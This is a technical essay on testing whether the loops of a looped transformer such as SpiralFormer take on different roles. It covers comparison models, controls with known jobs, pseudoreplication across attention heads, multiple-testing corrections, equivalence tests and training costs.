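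Separating those three requires interventions, such as transplanting attention patterns from one loop to another. Patterns from loops of different lengths have different dimensions, so the simplest transplants use a companion model that runs all its loops at the same resolution.

Feeding in a state from another loop needs more care. At constant resolution, a fully shared block treats the same state identically in every loop, so moving the complete state can't distinguish the explanations. The swap has to cover only part of the state, as in Liang and colleagues' test on a single relation token. (In SpiralFormer, even a complete swap would be informative, because resolution and pooling weights differ between loops.)

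Whether loops repeat one routine or divide the work depends partly on how we describe the operation. Following a red arrow and then a blue one sounds like two jobs, but it can also be described as one routine, "follow the arrow whose colour is stored in the state", run twice. Researchers should therefore name the operations before running the test. They should also use tasks with known intermediate answers, because on ordinary text nobody knows what loop 2 should have computed.

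### Which models to compare

| Comparison model | What it helps to separate | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Main design with random weights | Learned behaviour from effects of architecture and measurement | None |
| Four loops, all at resolution 1/2 | Changing resolution from looping | Language model |
| Four loops, resolutions reversed | Resolution from position in the run | Language model |
| 40 layers with separate weights | Effects of sharing weights from effects of depth | Language model |
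| Loops with known jobs | A real absence of roles from an insensitive test | Small model |

Comparing the trained model with randomly weighted copies is a minimum standard, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that correcting for artefacts seen with random weights is a low bar. If the trained model beats the copies, training matters, but any of the last three explanations in the first table could still account for the result.

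The unlooped model needs 40 layers because SpiralFormer runs eight layers four times and eight more once. The 24-layer model that Yu and colleagues used as a baseline is close to SpiralFormer in computation but not in depth. The 40-layer model would keep the resolution schedule and give every virtual layer its own weights. We could split its 32 middle layers into four groups of eight and compare the groups as if they were loops. If local mass, after the null correction, differed by 0.30 between the first and last groups but by only 0.03 between SpiralFormer's first and last loops, weight sharing would be preventing most of the change that depth normally brings.

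Reversing the schedule separates resolution from position. Let $C$ be the change in local mass from loop 1 to loop 4 in the main model, and $R$ the same change in the reversed model. If resolution contributes $a$ and position contributes $b$, and the two simply add, then

$$C = a + b, \qquad R = -a + b, \qquad a = \frac{C - R}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{C + R}{2}.$$

With $C = 0.30$ and $R = -0.10$, resolution accounts for 0.20 and position for 0.10. The constant-resolution model gives a second estimate of $b$. If the two estimates disagree, the effects don't simply add, and the calculation no longer applies.

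### A positive control with known jobs

If the whole procedure finds no division of work between the loops, there may be none, or the procedure may be unable to detect it. Running the procedure on a model whose loops have known roles can show which explanation is right.

The step-by-step graph models from Wu and colleagues are a natural starting point. Each loop has a known target, but all the loops do the same job of advancing one node. The models are therefore a negative control, and the test should find no specialisation in them.

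To build a task that gives the loops different roles, we could give every node a red arrow and a blue arrow, and train a four-loop model to take two red steps and then two blue ones. During training, we would score the model's position after each loop. The input would never include the order of colours, so the model would have to use its hidden state to track how many steps it had taken.

Some walks make the two controls easy to tell apart. Suppose the red arrows lead from A to B and back to A. Loops 1 and 3 then both start at A, but loop 1 should follow A's red arrow and loop 3 should follow A's blue arrow. If we copy loop 3's attention pattern into loop 1, the answer after loop 1 should change from A's red neighbour to A's blue neighbour. In the one-colour model, loops 1 and 3 also start at A but follow the same arrow, so the same copying should change nothing.

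The control can also show how poorly attention range indicates a loop's job. If the input lists the red arrows before the blue ones, the answer position at the end has to attend further back for red steps, so the early loops look long-range. If the blue arrows come first, the early loops look local, even though their job is the same. The training data should therefore include both orders.

If the procedure can't tell these two controls apart, a negative result on the language model is uninformative. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a stress test of claims about attention-head roles, follows this rule. It counts one of its tests, on a Llama model, as no evidence either way because the test turned out to be invalid.

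### Why 64 heads are not 64 observations

Heads in one model share their training data, their initial weights and the random variation of one training run. If that run produced late loops with unusually local attention, many heads will show the pattern. Treating those heads as independent samples is an error called pseudoreplication. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) avoids this error by comparing whole networks instead of the many interventions on each one.

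An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the change in local mass between loops 1 and 4 averages zero over all possible training runs. The change varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each model's 64 heads vary around that model's own value with a standard deviation of 0.10.

One model happens to show an average change of 0.05. If we treat its heads as 64 independent observations, the standard error is $0.10/\sqrt{64} = 0.0125$. The change is four standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.0002. But the spread of results from one training run to another is

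$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.0125^2} \approx 0.052 ,$$

so a change of 0.05 is quite ordinary. With these numbers, the head-by-head test would report a significant change in about 63 percent of models, when it should do so in 5 percent.

The number of independent observations that $m$ heads are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)r} ,$$

where $r$ is the share of the total variance that lies between models. Here $r = 0.05^2/(0.05^2 + 0.10^2) = 0.2$, so 64 heads are worth 4.7 observations. Even a million heads would be worth no more than 5. Training eight models, on the other hand, would cut the standard error to 0.018.

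More test questions don't show how much a result would vary between training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that 200 evaluation questions are not 200 training runs, because "training seeds are the units of replication". Shen and colleagues compare accuracy across five separately trained models, but the intervals on their attention statistics cover variation between puzzles. Their largest Sudoku difference, 0.244, has a margin of 0.002, which doesn't measure how much the difference would vary if they trained the model again.

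Researchers can test a claim about one model, such as Ouro-1.4B, using only that model, by sampling many texts and reporting the uncertainty across them. They need several training runs to support a claim about what looping or changing resolution does in general.

With eight runs, a sign-flip test is a simple choice. If there is no real change and the models' values are spread symmetrically around zero, each value is as likely to be negative as positive. We can therefore compare the observed total with the totals from all $2^8 = 256$ ways of assigning the signs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/256 \approx 0.008$. With five runs it would be $2/32 \approx 0.06$, so the p-value would stay above the usual threshold of 0.05 even if all five values had the same sign.

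### Choosing heads on one half of the data

Yu and colleagues used the same 500 sequences to select their dynamic heads and to measure them. We can easily split the sequences instead, picking heads on 250, fixing the list, and measuring on the other 250. We select heads separately for each trained model, using the same rule, because head 5 in one model has no counterpart in another.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applies this procedure to GPT-2 small on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Huang used 100 examples to find the five heads that mattered most and another 100 to test them. Disabling one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. For comparison, Huang tested 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 from the same layers as the chosen five. The average drops were 0.029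 and 0.051, and no set had as large an average drop as the chosen heads.

Using many random sets matters because a single set can give an unusual result. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), disabling one random set of heads in Pythia 1B raised a score from 4 percent to 36 percent, but the score averaged only 8 percent over eight further sets.

Huang's heads didn't pass every check. They seemed to matter more for copying than for arithmetic, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.078) and became weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the same difference was clear (p = 0.001). Testing only one of the two models could have been misleading.

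Two of Huang's points apply to loops. First, log-probability is a better outcome measure than accuracy, which can't fall below zero and may not change when a model becomes less confident. Second, heads should be switched off before the layer mixes them together. A common method does this afterwards, and its results were almost unrelated to those of the correct method (a correlation of 0.057), with no overlap between their top five heads. Copying a loop's pattern back into the same loop is a quick check for pattern transplants, because it should leave the output exactly the same.

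The choice of heads may also depend on which texts were sampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled their datasets 100 times and found that the recovered circuits often changed considerably. They recommend reporting the overlap between results, measured as the number of shared parts divided by the number found in either result. Two selections of 20 heads with 15 in common have an overlap of $15/25 = 0.6$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes averaging a similar measure over random seeds. For separately trained models, we would have to compare layers and loops instead of individual heads.

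### How many tests?

Comparing 64 heads on two statistics for each of the six pairs of loops takes 768 tests. If the loops did not differ, about 38 tests would still have p-values below 0.05.

Holm's correction accounts for the number of tests by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with $0.05/768$, the next with $0.05/767$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In the maze experiments by Shen and colleagues, four of the 12 comparisons between unequal and equal inputs had p-values below 0.05, but only one remained significant after the correction.

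With eight models, the sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.008, so no single head could pass the first threshold. The main test should therefore use one number per model, the average corrected change from loop 1 to loop 4 over the selected heads. Applying it to the main, constant-resolution and reversed models makes three tests, so the first threshold is 0.017, which eight runs can meet but six can't. The remaining comparisons can suggest ideas for a later study.

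*Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that its corrections cover only the listed tests, not the choices made before them. Researchers can limit those choices by writing down the main test, the head-selection rule and the predicted direction before looking at the results. There is no agreed standard beyond this. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation of a network is complete, and lists methods for testing thousands of components at once as future work.

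### When can we say that loops are the same?

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two loops are alike, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the loops differ. Researchers first choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, and conclude that the loops match only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

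Shen and colleagues replaced AIR's usual way of adding the puzzle with one that first passes it through a learned linear map, and accuracy was 59.6 percent instead of 60.0. The difference wasn't significant, but they rightly say that this doesn't establish equivalence. From their means and standard deviations over five runs of each version, the 90 percent interval for the difference is roughly −2.4 to 1.6 percentage points. This shows that the two versions are equivalent if a difference of 3 points is negligible, but it doesn't show equivalence if the limit is 2 points.

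The 40-layer model could help set the margin for loops, for example at a fifth of the difference between its first and last groups. If that difference were 0.30, the margin would be 0.06. In the 64-head example, eight models would give an interval of about 0.035 on either side of the average, which is narrow enough for this margin. A margin of 0.03 would need more models.

Both kinds of test need absolute effect sizes, such as a rise in local mass from 0.41 to 0.47, so that readers can judge whether the change matters.

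### What is cheap and what needs training

The null model, the held-out selection, the random-weight copies and the interventions work on existing models. Huang's full analysis of 144 heads took 199 seconds on a laptop-class processor. The controls with known jobs need new training, but only on a small scale. For comparison, each Sudoku model that Shen and colleagues trained took about four hours on one H200 graphics processor.

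The language models are the expensive part of such a test. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that few models other than the Pythia suite and OLMo 2 are available with several random seeds. Both are families of ordinary transformers, so researchers would probably have to train the looped models themselves.

Training the 410M SpiralFormer on 250 billion tokens takes roughly $7.5 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, based on the published figure for the compute needed to run it. But Yu and colleagues used much shorter runs, of $8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, to test how many layers to put in the loop. At that length, eight runs of each of the four language-model designs would take about as much compute as 3.4 full runs. Heads may still be changing at that point, so the test should include at least one full-length run to check that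 the pattern persists.

It makes sense to start by applying the null model to an already trained SpiralFormer. If the rise in local mass disappears after the correction, there is no shift left to explain with the 32 new runs.
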